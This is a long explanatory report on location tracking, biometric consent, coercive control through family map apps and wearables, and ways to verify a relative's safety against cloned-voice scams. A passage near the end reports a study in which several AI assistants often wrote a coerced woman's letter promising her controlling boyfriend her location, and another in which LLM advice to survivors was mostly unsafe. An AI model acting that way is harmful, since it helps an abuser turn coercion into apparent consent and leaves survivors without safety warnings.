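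Stacey Higginbotham, a policy fellow at Consumer Reports, said that Google routinely deletes footage from customers who don't pay, but that police can still get it if they ask before new data overwrites it. She compared the deleted footage to an email in the trash folder.

The footage is the only published picture of a suspect, so its survival was clearly good for the investigation. It also means that Guthrie could not reliably tell from her lack of a subscription whether Google had her video. Michelle Dahl of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, said that many user agreements require a warrant or the owner's consent before a company shares footage with police. She said others give the company ownership of the data, which lets it hand over footage without telling the customer.

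Doorbell cameras also record people who never agreed to it. Virginia residents sued Google in June, alleging that Nest cameras store the faceprints of passers-by without their consent (Law360, *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*). A court has since combined three such suits into one, according to Levine (2026), *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*. The claims have not been proven or settled.

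### What counts as biometric data, and what counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines biometric data broadly as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. A model of someone's gait or typing therefore counts if software uses it to recognise them, but their daily step count doesn't. The regulation forbids companies from processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and the obvious exception is explicit consent.

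It gives the same protection to data that reveals religion or health. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this includes data that reveals them only indirectly, so a company that used a watch's data to work out when the owner prays would very likely need an exception too.

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company has to ask for it separately from its other terms and make it as easy to withdraw as to give. If the company refuses to provide a service unless the customer agrees to something the service doesn't need, that consent probably isn't freely given. By that test, a company that runs a family map app can require location data, because the app can't work without it, but it can't require customers to let it sell that data to brokers.

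The GDPR doesn't apply to private household activity. A daughter in Madrid therefore has GDPR rights against the company that runs the map, but generally not against the father who looks at it.

In the United States, protection depends on the state. The best-known law, Illinois's biometric privacy act of 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face, but not gait or typing rhythm. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting the data, and it lets people sue. California's privacy law also covers gait and typing rhythm, but it relies mainly on letting people object after a company has started collecting.

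### Consent in practice

In 2021, small print under Life360's request for location access said the company might share the data for advertising, so users had agreed on paper. The request didn't mention that they could turn off the sale in the privacy settings. The Capitol Forum reports that about 3.6 million users asked to opt out of sales in 2024, less than 5% of the 83 million monthly users the app had by June 2025. This low share is poor evidence of consent, because it could mean either that nearly everyone was content or that hardly anyone knew about the setting.

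Older people often have monitoring because a relative arranged it. An 80-year-old who accepts a bed sensor to stop her son worrying may have agreed mainly to end an argument. If dementia leaves her unable to decide, English law requires whoever decides for her to act in her best interests and to consider less restrictive options. Relatives may misjudge those interests. In the trial by Howard and colleagues, people with dementia who had the full set of devices reported a lower quality of life, but their carers didn't notice it.

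Employees are in an even weaker position. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considers it unlikely that workers can freely refuse their employer, so it advises against relying on their consent in most cases. In Illinois, Latrina Cothron sued the burger chain White Castle because she had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, which the company said could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each worker can recover damages only once.

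For children under 13, American law leaves the choice to parents. Updated federal rules, published in April 2025, require companies to get separate permission from parents before sharing a child's data with third parties for most purposes. The rules limit sharing with data brokers, but they don't help a child who objects to a parent having the data.

Teenagers have tried collectively to refuse location tracking. In mid-2020 they used TikTok to encourage one another to leave bad reviews for Life360, a family location-sharing app, and more than a million one-star ratings in a month lowered its average rating from 4.6 to 2.7. Chris Hulls, the company's chief executive, responded with "bubbles", which show a teenager's approximate area, though parents could still see the exact location by taking one more step. He also paid teenagers to promote the app.

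### When refusing looks suspicious

Refusal gets harder as sharing becomes normal, even if nobody forces anyone. Insurance is the clearest case. Suppose five drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year, and it can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, $800. It then offers an accurate price to anyone who shares driving data:

| Round | Price without sharing | Who now gains by sharing |
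|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | The $400 and $600 drivers |
| 2 | $1,000 | The $800 driver |
| 3 | $1,100 | The $1,000 driver |
| 4 | $1,200 | Nobody, as only the $1,200 driver is left |

Economists call this unravelling. Each time the drivers who cost less to insure leave the pool, the average cost of those who remain rises. A careful driver who dislikes being tracked would end up paying $1,200 for cover that costs the insurer $400, so her privacy costs her $800 a year. Real insurers can't price this exactly and many people never switch, so the process usually stops well before it is complete. California's ban on using the data prevents it from starting.

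Within families, too, switching off location sharing can look suspicious. If half of teenagers who are hiding something switch it off, but only 5% of the others do, a teenager who is hiding something is 10 times as likely to switch it off. If 40% of the others do, she is only 1.25 times as likely, and her father learns almost nothing from it. A daughter's reasons for wanting an afternoon to herself are the same in both cases, but in the first she has to explain them. For someone with a controlling partner, switching off can be dangerous.

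### People who are glad to be watched

Many people reasonably want this kind of monitoring. Life360 says it sent 85 billion notifications of safe arrival in 2025, many of which must have spared somebody a worried phone call. Lantzos and colleagues cite research reviews that found 90% of users prefer passive recognition to typing their credentials. Drivers can also benefit. The FTC notes that while the ban on GM lasts, GM owners are still allowed to send their driving data directly to their insurer to get a discount.

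The survey evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. Someone who would rather not type a password may still not want a company to store data about their gait. Life360 reports a net promoter score of 60, which is the percentage of customers who rate their likelihood of recommending the app at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it 6 or below. At least 60% must therefore have given it a 9 or 10. But the score isn't broken down between parents who installed the app and teenagers who had to carry it, and the 2020 reviews suggest that the two groups might answer quite differently.

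Users can also like Life360's map but object to the company selling their location data. Samira Madi, a student in Texas, had used Life360 since she was 15 and didn't mind the company sharing her location for advertising, which it had disclosed. When The Markup told her who was buying the data and on what scale, she said she'd had no idea it "would be passed around this way".

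## What happens when the person watching is a controlling partner?

Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolation and threat by which one person dominates a partner or relative. An abuser can often open the same family map that a worried father uses, so he doesn't need to buy location records from a broker. Accurate signals that help a father find a missing daughter also help a violent husband find a wife who has left him. Men are also victims, but most of the research concerns women with abusive male partners, so the examples here do too.

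### Why ordinary security fails

Phone security mostly assumes that the attacker is a stranger. Once somebody enters the right password, the system treats them as the owner.

For *A Stalker’s Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) held focus groups in New York with 39 survivors of partner abuse, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. They call the typical abuser a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in as a legitimate user would and does harm through the normal menus.

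Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled her accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. Twenty-eight described women who had given their passwords while the relationship was good, to show that they could be trusted. Participants gave 47 reports of abusers using location services, including tools for finding lost phones or keeping up with friends. Only three participants described confirmed spyware, though 15 suspected it. These numbers don't show how common each method is, because many of the reports came from professionals describing their clients, but they suggest that an abuser rarely needs special software.

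| Protection | What it assumes | Why it fails against a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Passcode | Nobody else knows it | He has seen her type it, or made her tell him |
| Security question | Only she knows the answer | He knows her life history |
| Code sent to a trusted phone | The phone is hers | He may own it or pay for it |
| Fewer checks in familiar places | An intruder would take the phone elsewhere | He lives there |
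| Request for consent | She can say no | Refusing may be dangerous |
| Notice that sharing has stopped | The person watching means well | It tells him that she is pulling away |

Asking about a childhood pet can expose a kidnapper's bluff, but a husband knows the pet's name too.

An abuser who owns the account keeps power over the victim even after she understands what he can see. One survivor's husband had put her phone in his name, and the phone company wouldn't change it. A case worker described clients who couldn't leave a partner's phone plan because a sick grandmother had only that number. At least ten participants described abusers who gave phones to children they shared with the victim. After a separation, she may not be allowed to remove such a phone, because he has a legal right to contact the child. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of the records Google keeps about its users,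 warns that sharing an account's password gives access to much more than email.

A controlling partner can learn a lot from signals that give a father little information. If a woman has said she will be at home all day, 6,000 steps suggest that she went out, and her partner can demand to know where. In Forensic Focus' *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge*, Pickering, who leads the technology abuse team at the British charity Refuge, describes abusers inferring survivors' movements from step counts on watches, rings and fitness bands.

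More data doesn't necessarily satisfy a controlling partner. In *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, a study of survivors of coercive control, a woman called Alison said her partner tracked her phone and kept questioning her about where she was. She said she was "constantly made to feel" that she was lying. Location data can show that a woman is at a friend's flat, but a jealous partner will then want to know who else is there.

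### Safety products in the wrong hands

Researchers call a product dual-use if it has a legitimate purpose but also suits an abuser, as a phone finder does. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against software for spying on partners, cites research that found many parental-control apps installed from outside the official store work as covert surveillance tools. These apps also often send sensitive data without encryption. An older review, Durham University's *Protecting Womens Safety*, found a few apps designed for watching women. One, named as a tool for husbands to track their wives, ran hidden on the phone and sent its location to a website.

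Care technology has the same weakness. Refuge warns that abusers can manipulate telecare systems and personal alarms to stop survivors from seeking help. A pendant alarm is supposed to reach someone outside the home, so it could fail the wearer if her abuser answers it. *Post-separation Parenting Apps as Tools for Control and Resistance*, published in *Violence Against Women* in March 2026, examines apps that professionals increasingly recommend to separated parents when one has abused the other.

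### Mina's watch

Refuge, the largest specialist domestic abuse charity in the UK, describes a survivor it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind in her rush to escape. Her abuser got into the cloud accounts linked to it and found the emergency accommodation where she was staying.

The watch wasn't with her, so its location would have shown only the home she had left. But it was linked to her phone through the cloud, and he arrived at the refuge within days, according to Big Issue's *Technology is creating new ways for domestic abusers to track victims*. Presumably the account showed him where her phone was. He also used the data to post documents to her and to confirm her exact location to the police, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*.

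Police recovered the watch and gave it back to Mina, who deactivated it and got rid of it. At her next refuge, a private investigator hired by her abuser found her, and Refuge suspects the investigator also used tracking technology. When she reported this, the police told her there had been no crime because she had "not come to any harm".

The case shows that an old link between devices can matter more than the devices a woman takes with her. Someone leaving in a hurry may remember her phone but is unlikely to review every account it shares with a watch, a tablet or a car.

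### What the referral figures count

Refuge reports that referrals to its specialist team rose by more than 62% in 2025 compared with 2024, and that the last three months of the year were the busiest quarter on record. It separately reports that the team received 967 referrals from April 2025 to March 2026, up 78% from 542 in the previous 12 months. The two periods share nine months, so the figures partly measure the same rise.

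The team handles economic abuse as well as technology abuse. Of the 967 survivors, 414 reported some economic abuse, such as a partner forcing them to take out a car loan, compared with 198 of the 542 a year earlier. Without these cases, referrals rose 61%, from 344 to 553. Survivors who reported economic abuse account for about half of the growth, or 216 of the 425 extra referrals, although some had probably experienced technology abuse as well.

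Press reports disagree about the period covered by another figure, 829 referrals. The Independent gives it as the total for 2025, up from 512 in 2024. This is very probably right, because the rise from 512 to 829 is 62%, the same as Refuge's annual figure. If all 829 referrals had come in one quarter, there would have been only 138 in the other nine months of the year to March.

Referrals count the people who reach one charity's specialists, so better publicity or more staff could raise the number without any change in abuse. They also don't show how many cases involved a watch or a map. Surveys of the public measure experience more directly. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults, in which 51% had experienced some form of abuse through technology. Of those,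 37% said it came from a current or former partner, which is about 19% of all adults. That figure covers every kind of technology abuse, so the share whose partner tracked them must be lower.

### When tracking counts as care

In October 2024 the regulator commissioned a survey of 2,046 Australian adults' attitudes. The eSafety Commissioner's *Track, harass, repeat* (2025) reports that 13.6% agreed it was reasonable for a partner to expect to track "you" whenever they wanted with a location-sharing app. The ranges in this table are 95% margins of error, calculated here as if each group were a simple random sample.

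| Group | People asked | Agreed | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,046 | 13.6% | 12–15% |
| Aged 18–24 | 99 | 18.6% | 11–26% |
| Aged 35–44 | 348 | 18.9% | 15–23% |
| Aged 65–74 | 315 | 6.0% | 3–9% |

The eSafety Commissioner's announcement, *Youth support for tracking apps raises red flag for coercive control*, emphasised that almost one in five young adults agreed. Almost one in five people aged 35 to 44 also agreed, and the youngest group was small. The survey doesn't show that anybody tracked a partner. Because the question was about a partner tracking "you", some of those who agreed may only have been willing to share their own location.

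More people, 23.3%, thought it reasonable for a partner to expect the codes to their devices. Married people agreed more often than divorced people, which the regulator acknowledges may reflect convenience and trust. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, doesn't object to couples sharing their locations, but she worries about the expectation that one partner can track the other at any time.

Many young people see tracking as affectionate. Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people and held focus groups with 28 people aged 16 to 25. Everyone in the groups had shared their location with a partner or knew someone who had, and most saw tracking a partner as protective. They said that stopping location sharing suggests distrust, which makes it hard to opt out.

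The researchers also describe the case of Lilie James, a water polo coach whom her former boyfriend, Paul Thijssen, murdered in Sydney in October 2023. An inquest heard that he had followed her location on Snapchat, and that a mutual friend had taken this as a sign of love. The friend misread a warning sign, although the app didn't cause the murder, which Thijssen planned carefully.

Young people in the focus groups said location tracking usually began with their parents. Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto argue that this makes surveillance by friends and partners seem normal. This is plausible, but their evidence is what young people said about themselves, and no experiment has tested it. The regulator's survey suggests it can't be the whole explanation, because the 35- to 44-year-olds were just as accepting and mostly grew up before families could track phones.

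Controlling behaviour also happens outside couples. *Coercive control, gaslighting and the digital lives of young people* (ANROWS, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 young people told the Australian service Kids Helpline about behaviour resembling coercive control among their peers, often in close friendships, between January 2024 and July 2025.

### "I only want to know you're safe"

Abusers already ask for proof. Big Issue describes a woman called Jayne whose partner pressed her for her login details to "prove she wasn't cheating", then used her banking and shopping apps to take out a loan in her name. *So-called privacy breeds evil* analysed 556 stories about spying on a partner from online infidelity forums. Many posters boasted about the spying, advised others on how to avoid detection, or asked what to do next, and the researchers identified common ways they justified it.

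Fear of kidnappers is a more respectable reason to watch someone all day than suspicion of cheating. If families came to expect continuous proof that each member was safe, a controlling man could ask for it without seeming jealous. He could point to the risk of cloned voices and to the neighbours, who all share their locations. His partner would have to explain why she objected, and friends who happily share theirs might think her unreasonable.

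Better technology would make this worse, because the signals that close gaps for an anxious father would also close gaps that a woman with a controlling partner might need. She can now leave her phone at her sister's house while she sees a solicitor, so that her partner doesn't find out. A phone that recognised its owner by touch or gait and reported the result would show that somebody else had it, or that nobody did. A watch that reported her pulse would show when she had taken it off.

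Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, tested how AI assistants respond to coerced consent. In their script, a woman says she refused to share her location, her boyfriend was upset, and she now thinks it was her fault. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises and promises to comply. The researchers sent versions of this request to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

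GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter giving in to the controlling partner. The other five models declined to write it 70% of the time in English but only 20% in Chinese. The rate also varied with his stated reason. They declined 45% of the time when the reason was only love, 67% when the woman added that "he just wants to look after me and keep me safe", and 45% when she said that an ex had cheated on him.

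Protection was the excuse that worked least often on these assistants, though it still worked about a third of the time on the five weaker ones. The assistants also had information that most friends and police officers would lack, because the request described how he had reacted to her refusal. Someone who later saw only the shared map would think the couple had agreed to share their locations.

The letter matters because it makes her refusal look like consent, in her own words. A tap on "Allow" does the same. The app records that she agreed but not that he was standing beside her. Data protection law is little help because it generally doesn't cover private use at home.

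### People whom location sharing has protected

Many women share their location to protect themselves from men. For *You're Never Really Safe*, Wood and Fabian (2024) interviewed 10 young women and 10 mothers of young women in the UK about sexual violence. Young women described relief at sharing their location with parents, partners or friends. One mother could see her daughter on a map when the daughter went on a date, and the daughter sometimes asked her to ring if she wasn't home by a certain time.

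Another mother, Jane, said friends had rescued her daughter during a serious sexual assault. The daughter couldn't write a message but managed to jab at her phone, and her friends received strange texts. They found her on Snapchat's map and went there, and the police came later.

This is one mother's account of what happened to her daughter, but it shows how sharing can work. The daughter had chosen friends who would come if she needed them. They could tell from her garbled messages that something was wrong, and they could see on the map where to go. Without the messages, her location would probably have looked the same as on any other evening out.

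Wood and Fabian say that research on whether location tracking reduces assaults is limited. They note that safety apps make women feel safer, but that critics consider them reactive and open to abuse by partners and relatives. According to *Considerations for App Developers*, American advocates for survivors tested a number of safety apps and found that many didn't send the alerts or locations they were supposed to. A failed alert can be worse than having no app, because a woman who thinks help is coming may not try anything else.

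Survivors can also benefit from devices that put them at risk. A doorbell camera can record an ex-partner who breaks a court order by coming to the house, but if he still has the login, it can also show him when she leaves. Brookfield, Fyson and Goulden interviewed professionals and survivors in the UK about doorbells, indoor cameras and location apps, and their guidance covers benefits as well as risks. Giving up phones would be a poor solution because survivors need them to reach their children and the people who support them.

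The useful distinction is whether the person being watched decides who can see her location. Jane's daughter did and, as far as the account shows, could have removed those people without fear, but Mina had no such choice.

### Stopping without being noticed

Phones now have tools for reviewing who can see the user's information. Safety Check, introduced on iPhones in 2022, shows which people and apps have access and lets her stop sharing with one or all of them at once. It also has a button for leaving the screen quickly. The tool is useful for someone who has already left her partner, or who has forgotten an old link like Mina's. But it can't hide that she has stopped sharing, because her position disappears from his map.

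iPhones and Android phones can also warn a user when an unknown Bluetooth tracker seems to be travelling with her. That helps against a tag in a handbag. It does nothing about a phone or watch that she knows she is carrying, and the warning itself creates a decision, since removing the tag may tell him that she has found it.

Changing passwords helps only if the controlling partner can't get the new ones. At least seven survivors told Freed and colleagues that their abuser got back in whatever they did. Professionals often advise buying a new phone that he doesn't own, but many women can't afford one. Specialists such as Refuge's *Secure your tech* team help survivors secure their devices. The order of the steps matters because a woman may need somewhere safe to go before he notices a change.

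AI assistants are an unreliable substitute for that help. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Chang et al., 2026) tested four models, two of them built for survivors. Experts rated most of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings.

Quiet withdrawal depends on how often the data goes missing for innocent reasons. Suppose a woman switches off sharing on one afternoon in 100 and her husband notices every gap. The other figures are also invented:

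| Other afternoons with an innocent gap | Chance that a given gap was deliberate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 20% | 5% |

If a location-sharing service often fails because of a weak signal or a flat battery, most gaps will be innocent, and a controlling partner will find it hard to prove that a woman turned it off on purpose. If the service almost never fails, he can infer that nearly every gap is deliberate. Some abusers will punish any gap, so frequent failures help only when the man still needs a reason to punish her. They also make the service less useful to other families, such as a father whose daughter really is missing.

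Designers could build in such cover deliberately by showing only a rough area, updating at irregular times, or letting a woman pause the service without telling the people who follow her. The rough area would have to keep her exact location hidden, unlike Life360's "bubbles", which parents could get past with one more step. Feeding the app false data is another possibility, but a woman whose partner catches a contradiction may be in more danger than if she had shown nothing.

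Leonie Tanczer, who studies technology and abuse at University College London, told Big Issue that companies could already add discreet privacy modes, stronger permissions, and delays or a second check before one device can access another. A delay would have given Mina time, provided the warning had gone to her and not to the watch. The second check would have to use something her partner didn't control.

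Passive recognition might help here. Freed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system could use behaviour to tell an abuser from his victim, and *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) studies whether a phone can detect both who is using it and what they are doing. *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* discusses protecting a support app with hidden areas, a quick exit, and a check of typing patterns to confirm that the survivor is the person opening it. It warns that most apps are designed for people with private access to their own phone, which some survivors don't have.

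The error rates make this hard to rely on. A model trained on a shared phone may learn to accept both users, and a frightened woman typing quickly may not match her own profile, so the app could shut her out when she most needs it. Recording who used the phone seems more promising than locking anyone out, because a mistake does less harm. But the record would have to stay hidden. One survivor in New York kept a journal of incidents on her device, and her abuser forced her to give up the password and deleted the journal.

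### What the law can do

In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative has been a crime since December 2015. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect. That can mean making the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or causing alarm or distress serious enough to disrupt the victim's daily life. Since 2023 the offence has also covered former partners who no longer live together.

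Police officers therefore probably applied too narrow a test when they told Mina that there was no crime because she had come to no harm. She told The Independent that she couldn't relax, sleep properly or feel settled anywhere. Getting into someone's account without permission is also an offence under the Computer Misuse Act, even if no harm follows. Pickering told Forensic Focus that survivors' cases almost never lead to charges under that law, though Refuge sees such access every day. She said police often grade technology abuse as low to medium risk, and take the survivor's phone for analysis even though the evidence is usually on the abuser's.

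Big Issue reports that another woman, Leila, applied for council housing to get away from her ex-partner, who hacked her email to intercept the replies. Police said they couldn't arrest him because he hadn't caused any harm with the information. A family that waits for harm before worrying about a shared map makes the same mistake, because the map would let a controlling partner find the woman trying to get away from him.

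Scotland's 2018 law avoids part of the problem. Prosecutors need to show that a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to cause physical or psychological harm, but not that it actually caused harm. New South Wales made coercive control of a current or former partner a crime in July 2024, nine months after Lilie James was murdered there.

Coerced consent remains hard to prosecute under any of these laws. A man who forced his wife to hand over her password can claim that she gave it willingly, and the app's records will be consistent with his claim. Proving coercion takes evidence about the rest of the relationship, such as threats in old messages or what she told a friend at the time.

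## What can confirm that someone is safe without continuous monitoring?

A family can also wait to check until it has a reason to worry. It can phone, use a word agreed in advance or ask a neighbour to help. No record builds up between checks, so data brokers have little to buy and a controlling partner has much less to study. But somebody has to think of checking, often while frightened.

### Calling back

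A mother who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring her daughter on a number she saved earlier. A scammer can copy the daughter's voice, but the new call goes to the daughter's own phone. If the daughter answers and talks normally, her mother can be almost certain that it is her and that she is alive. The conversation also tells the mother something about her daughter's condition, though a captive can be made to sound normal. The call reduces the daughter's privacy very little, because the phone company logs calls anyway.

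A criminal can defeat a call-back by taking over the daughter's number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to his own SIM card. Malware on her phone might also redirect her calls. Both attacks have to be prepared against a particular person, so they are unattractive to someone who dials strangers all day. Call-backs fail much more often because nobody answers, or because the criminal has forbidden the mother to hang up. If she can't hang up, a husband or neighbour can ring the daughter from a second phone while she keeps him talking.

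Nobody seems to have run a trial of call-backs. The evidence consists of cases like Deborah Del Mastro's, in which one answered call ended the fraud. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) developed a technical defence against cloned voices, mainly for call centres, but they think relatives can often protect themselves by calling back, staying calm and asking personal questions.

### Asking someone nearby

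If the daughter doesn't answer, or answers and sounds odd, the best evidence comes from someone who can go and look at her. A colleague who finds her at her desk can recognize her and see whether she is hurt or anyone is standing over her, which is more evidence of her condition than any device signal provides.

A family that asks a colleague to check on someone has to ask whether the colleague can see her now. "Her car is outside" and "she texted me an hour ago" are signals that a kidnapper could have produced. Asking someone nearby also doesn't work at 3 a.m. for a person who lives alone, unless a neighbour has a key. In an abusive home, the person nearest to her may be the danger, so she should choose the contacts herself.

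Her family needs a short list of phone numbers in advance, such as those of her workplace's reception, a flatmate and a neighbour. Calling these people reveals that her family is worried, which could embarrass her if it happens every month. If none of them can help, the police can visit, though needless visits carry risks.

### One location, once

A phone can send a single position when someone asks for it. For example, a father can request his daughter's location through a messaging or map app, and she decides whether to share it. On an iPhone she can share it for an hour, until the end of the day or indefinitely, so the request stays a single check only if she picks a short option.

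A reply to a one-time location request is slightly better evidence that someone is safe than continuous location sharing, because it is fresh and somebody with access to the phone has just approved it. That person may not be the phone's owner, and approval doesn't show whether the owner is free.

The main advantage of a single location request is privacy. A map that updates every five minutes records 288 positions a day, or about 105,000 a year, while a father who asks twice a month receives 24 a year. Even a few positions can identify a person, but 24 spread over a year reveal little about a person's routine. The advantage disappears if a jealous husband asks for his wife's location 20 times a day, because this amounts to continuous monitoring, and she may be no freer to refuse his requests than to refuse constant tracking.

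A daughter who is unconscious can't approve anything. A timed check-in covers that case, because it sends her location when she fails to respond.

### Code words

A code word is a secret that relatives agree on in person and ask for when a call seems suspicious. The FBI recommends one, and so does Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau. It can be weaker than a password because a caller gets only one or two guesses before the relative hangs up, while an attacker with a stolen password file may be able to try millions. If the family picks a word at random from 5,000, each guess has a one in 5,000 chance of being right.

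However, families rarely pick a code word at random, and a scammer will try obvious choices such as a pet's name first. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, advises against using birthdays and pet names. It also recommends having a different word for each group, such as relatives and colleagues, and practising regularly.

Someone who gives the right code word is probably who they claim to be, because few other people know it. But the word doesn't show that they are free, since a captive can be forced to give it. The family therefore needs a separate duress word, which they can agree on when they choose the code word.

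A caller who gets the family code word wrong isn't necessarily an impostor. A daughter calling from a hospital with a concussion may have forgotten it, and if her mother hangs up and does nothing more, she is left without help. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, recommends hanging up if the caller can't answer, then calling back on the usual number or asking another relative.

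A code word also becomes less secure with use, because anyone who overhears it can repeat it later. A scammer can even get it in advance by calling the daughter in her mother's cloned voice and asking, "What was our word again?"

The anoni.net article describes a blogger's way for family members to verify each other on a suspicious call. They all scan the same QR code into an authenticator app, the kind that produces codes for signing in to websites. Each phone then combines the same secret key with the current time to produce the same six digits, which change every 30 seconds. On the call, each person reads out half of the code to prove that they have it. A scammer who guesses three digits has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and an old code no longer works.

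A scammer who rings mother and daughter at the same time could still defeat the rotating code by passing each woman's half to the other within the 30 seconds. The code also comes from a phone rather than a person's memory, so a kidnapped woman can't give it without her phone, but a kidnapper who has unlocked her phone can. She could still give a spoken word from memory. A spoken word is also clearly better for a grandmother who doesn't use apps.

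EFF, an American digital rights group, thinks it's fine to write down the code word, because a scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. This is sound advice for guarding against strangers, but not for someone whose partner reads her notes. EFF also notes that asking for the word gives a frightened person a moment to think, which may help as much as the answer does.

### How many families have one?

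The best available figures come from Malwarebytes (2026), a company that sells security software. In March it surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Its press release gives the share who had created a family code word as 13%, but its report on the same survey, *Face Value* (2026), gives it as 18%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because both figures come from the same respondents. In either case, most respondents had not created one, although 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness.

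Some people adopt a code word only after a scare. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity, describes a participant who knew of older people getting fake family emergency calls in AI-generated voices. Her family then agreed on code words without guidance from any institution. A spoken code word suits people who can't inspect a face on a video call.

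Nobody seems to have tested whether relatives remember the word during a convincing ransom call. Laboratory studies generally find that stress makes it harder to recall things learned earlier, so practice probably matters. If the mother and daughter each have an independent 80% chance of remembering it when frightened, both will remember it only 64% of the time, and the family will need another method the other 36%.

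### Questions about shared memories

A question about a shared memory needs no preparation. If the mother asks something that only her daughter would know, a right answer is evidence of identity, but like a code word, it doesn't show that the daughter is free.

The method depends on the answer not being written down anywhere. A daughter's posts or a hacked email account may reveal it. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* describes scammers who used details from data breaches to seem genuine when they pressed a participant's boyfriend for money through Apple Pay. A scammer with years of someone's messages could have an AI model search them for the answer while the mother waits for a reply.

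Asking more questions adds little protection if one source contains all the answers. If a scammer has a 20% chance of knowing each of three answers, and the answers come from different places, his chance of knowing all three is 0.8%. If all three are in one chat history that he has a 20% chance of having stolen, his chance stays at 20%. A good question is therefore about something recent and trivial that was only discussed aloud, such as what burned in the oven on Sunday.

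In an NPR story, Eman El-Sheikh, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of West Florida, suggested a subtler version, which is to say something that the loved one is likely to respond to in a certain way. A mother could ask whether Uncle Pete liked the cake when there is no Uncle Pete. An impostor will probably play along, but her real daughter should be confused. A daughter in real distress might ignore the question, so an odd reply calls for another check. A genuine relative with dementia may fail both kinds of question.

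### Comparing keys once

Encrypted messaging apps can recognise a daughter's phone without relying on her voice or memory. When she installs the app, her phone creates a pair of very long numbers called keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the company's server gives the public key to her contacts. Her mother's app uses the public key to encrypt messages for that phone and to check that replies come from it.

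The weak point is the server, because someone who controlled it could give the mother an impostor's key, and her app would then accept the impostor's messages as her daughter's. The company may never do this, but *PairSonic* (2024) notes that apps like Signal can't, by default, protect people against an active attacker who impersonates a contact.

The remedy is to compare keys in person:

1. Each app computes a number from the two public keys. Signal calls it a safety number.
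2. Mother and daughter check that the numbers match, usually by scanning a QR code from one phone with the other.
3. From then on, the app ties messages to those keys and warns the mother if her daughter's key changes.

A key also changes when somebody buys a new phone or reinstalls the app, so most warnings are harmless, and people learn to ignore them. Warnings are much more useful to a family that treats them as a reason to call. Comparing keys is tedious, too, because it covers only two people at a time, so a family of five has ten pairs to check. PairSonic instead lets a group hold their phones together for a few seconds, and its designers found in a laboratory study that groups could use it effectively. In 2023, WhatsApp announced key transparency, a partly automatic alternative in which phones check keys against a log without people having to meet.

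Matching keys prove which device sent a message, but not that its owner is free. A daughter might type "I'm fine" on the sofa, her husband might type it on her unlocked phone, or she might type it while a kidnapper dictates. All three messages use the same private key, so the app accepts each one and shows her mother the same name. A message is equally likely to pass the check whether or not the daughter is free, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 for freedom. Passing is still strong evidence that the sender isn't a distant scammer, who wouldn't have the key. The app company may learn when mother and daughter exchange messages, but the check needs no location or pulse data.

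*CallShield* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary phone calls. Two phones share a secret key. During a call, one hides a random 64-bit number in the sound, and the other combines that number with the key and sends the result back the same way. A recording of an earlier call fails because the number changes each time, and a cloned voice fails because the impostor doesn't have the key. The sound carries only 25 bits a second, so the random number alone takes about 2.6 seconds to send. CallShield is a research system, and it too would accept a call that a kidnapper made from the daughter's phone.

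In a real emergency, a daughter who has lost her phone may call from a stranger's. That phone doesn't have her cryptographic keys, so her mother still needs the code word or the shared memory to confirm who is calling.

### Challenges for live calls

Other researchers test the voice or face itself by asking the caller to do something that software imitates badly. Live voice conversion software changes a scammer's voice into the daughter's as he talks. The software is trained mostly on ordinary speech, so whispering or talking over music may break the imitation.

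Mittal and colleagues recorded 100 people speaking normally and doing 20 such tasks, then converted the recordings into one another's voices, which produced 1.6 million fakes. Ten tasks worked well enough to keep. Listeners then judged a deliberately difficult selection, made up of good-quality fakes and real recordings in equal numbers:

| What the speaker did | Listeners who judged correctly |
|---|---|
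| Spoke normally | 52.2% |
| Said foreign words | 58.5% |
| Whispered | 69.6% |
| Spoke in a high pitch | 84.5% |
| Cupped a hand over the mouth | 84.9% |
| Spoke over instrumental music | 89.2% |

Listeners did barely better than chance with normal speech, but reached 85% with a single sentence spoken through a cupped hand, which takes about six seconds. Across the ten tasks, software scored 87.7% and people scored 72.6%.

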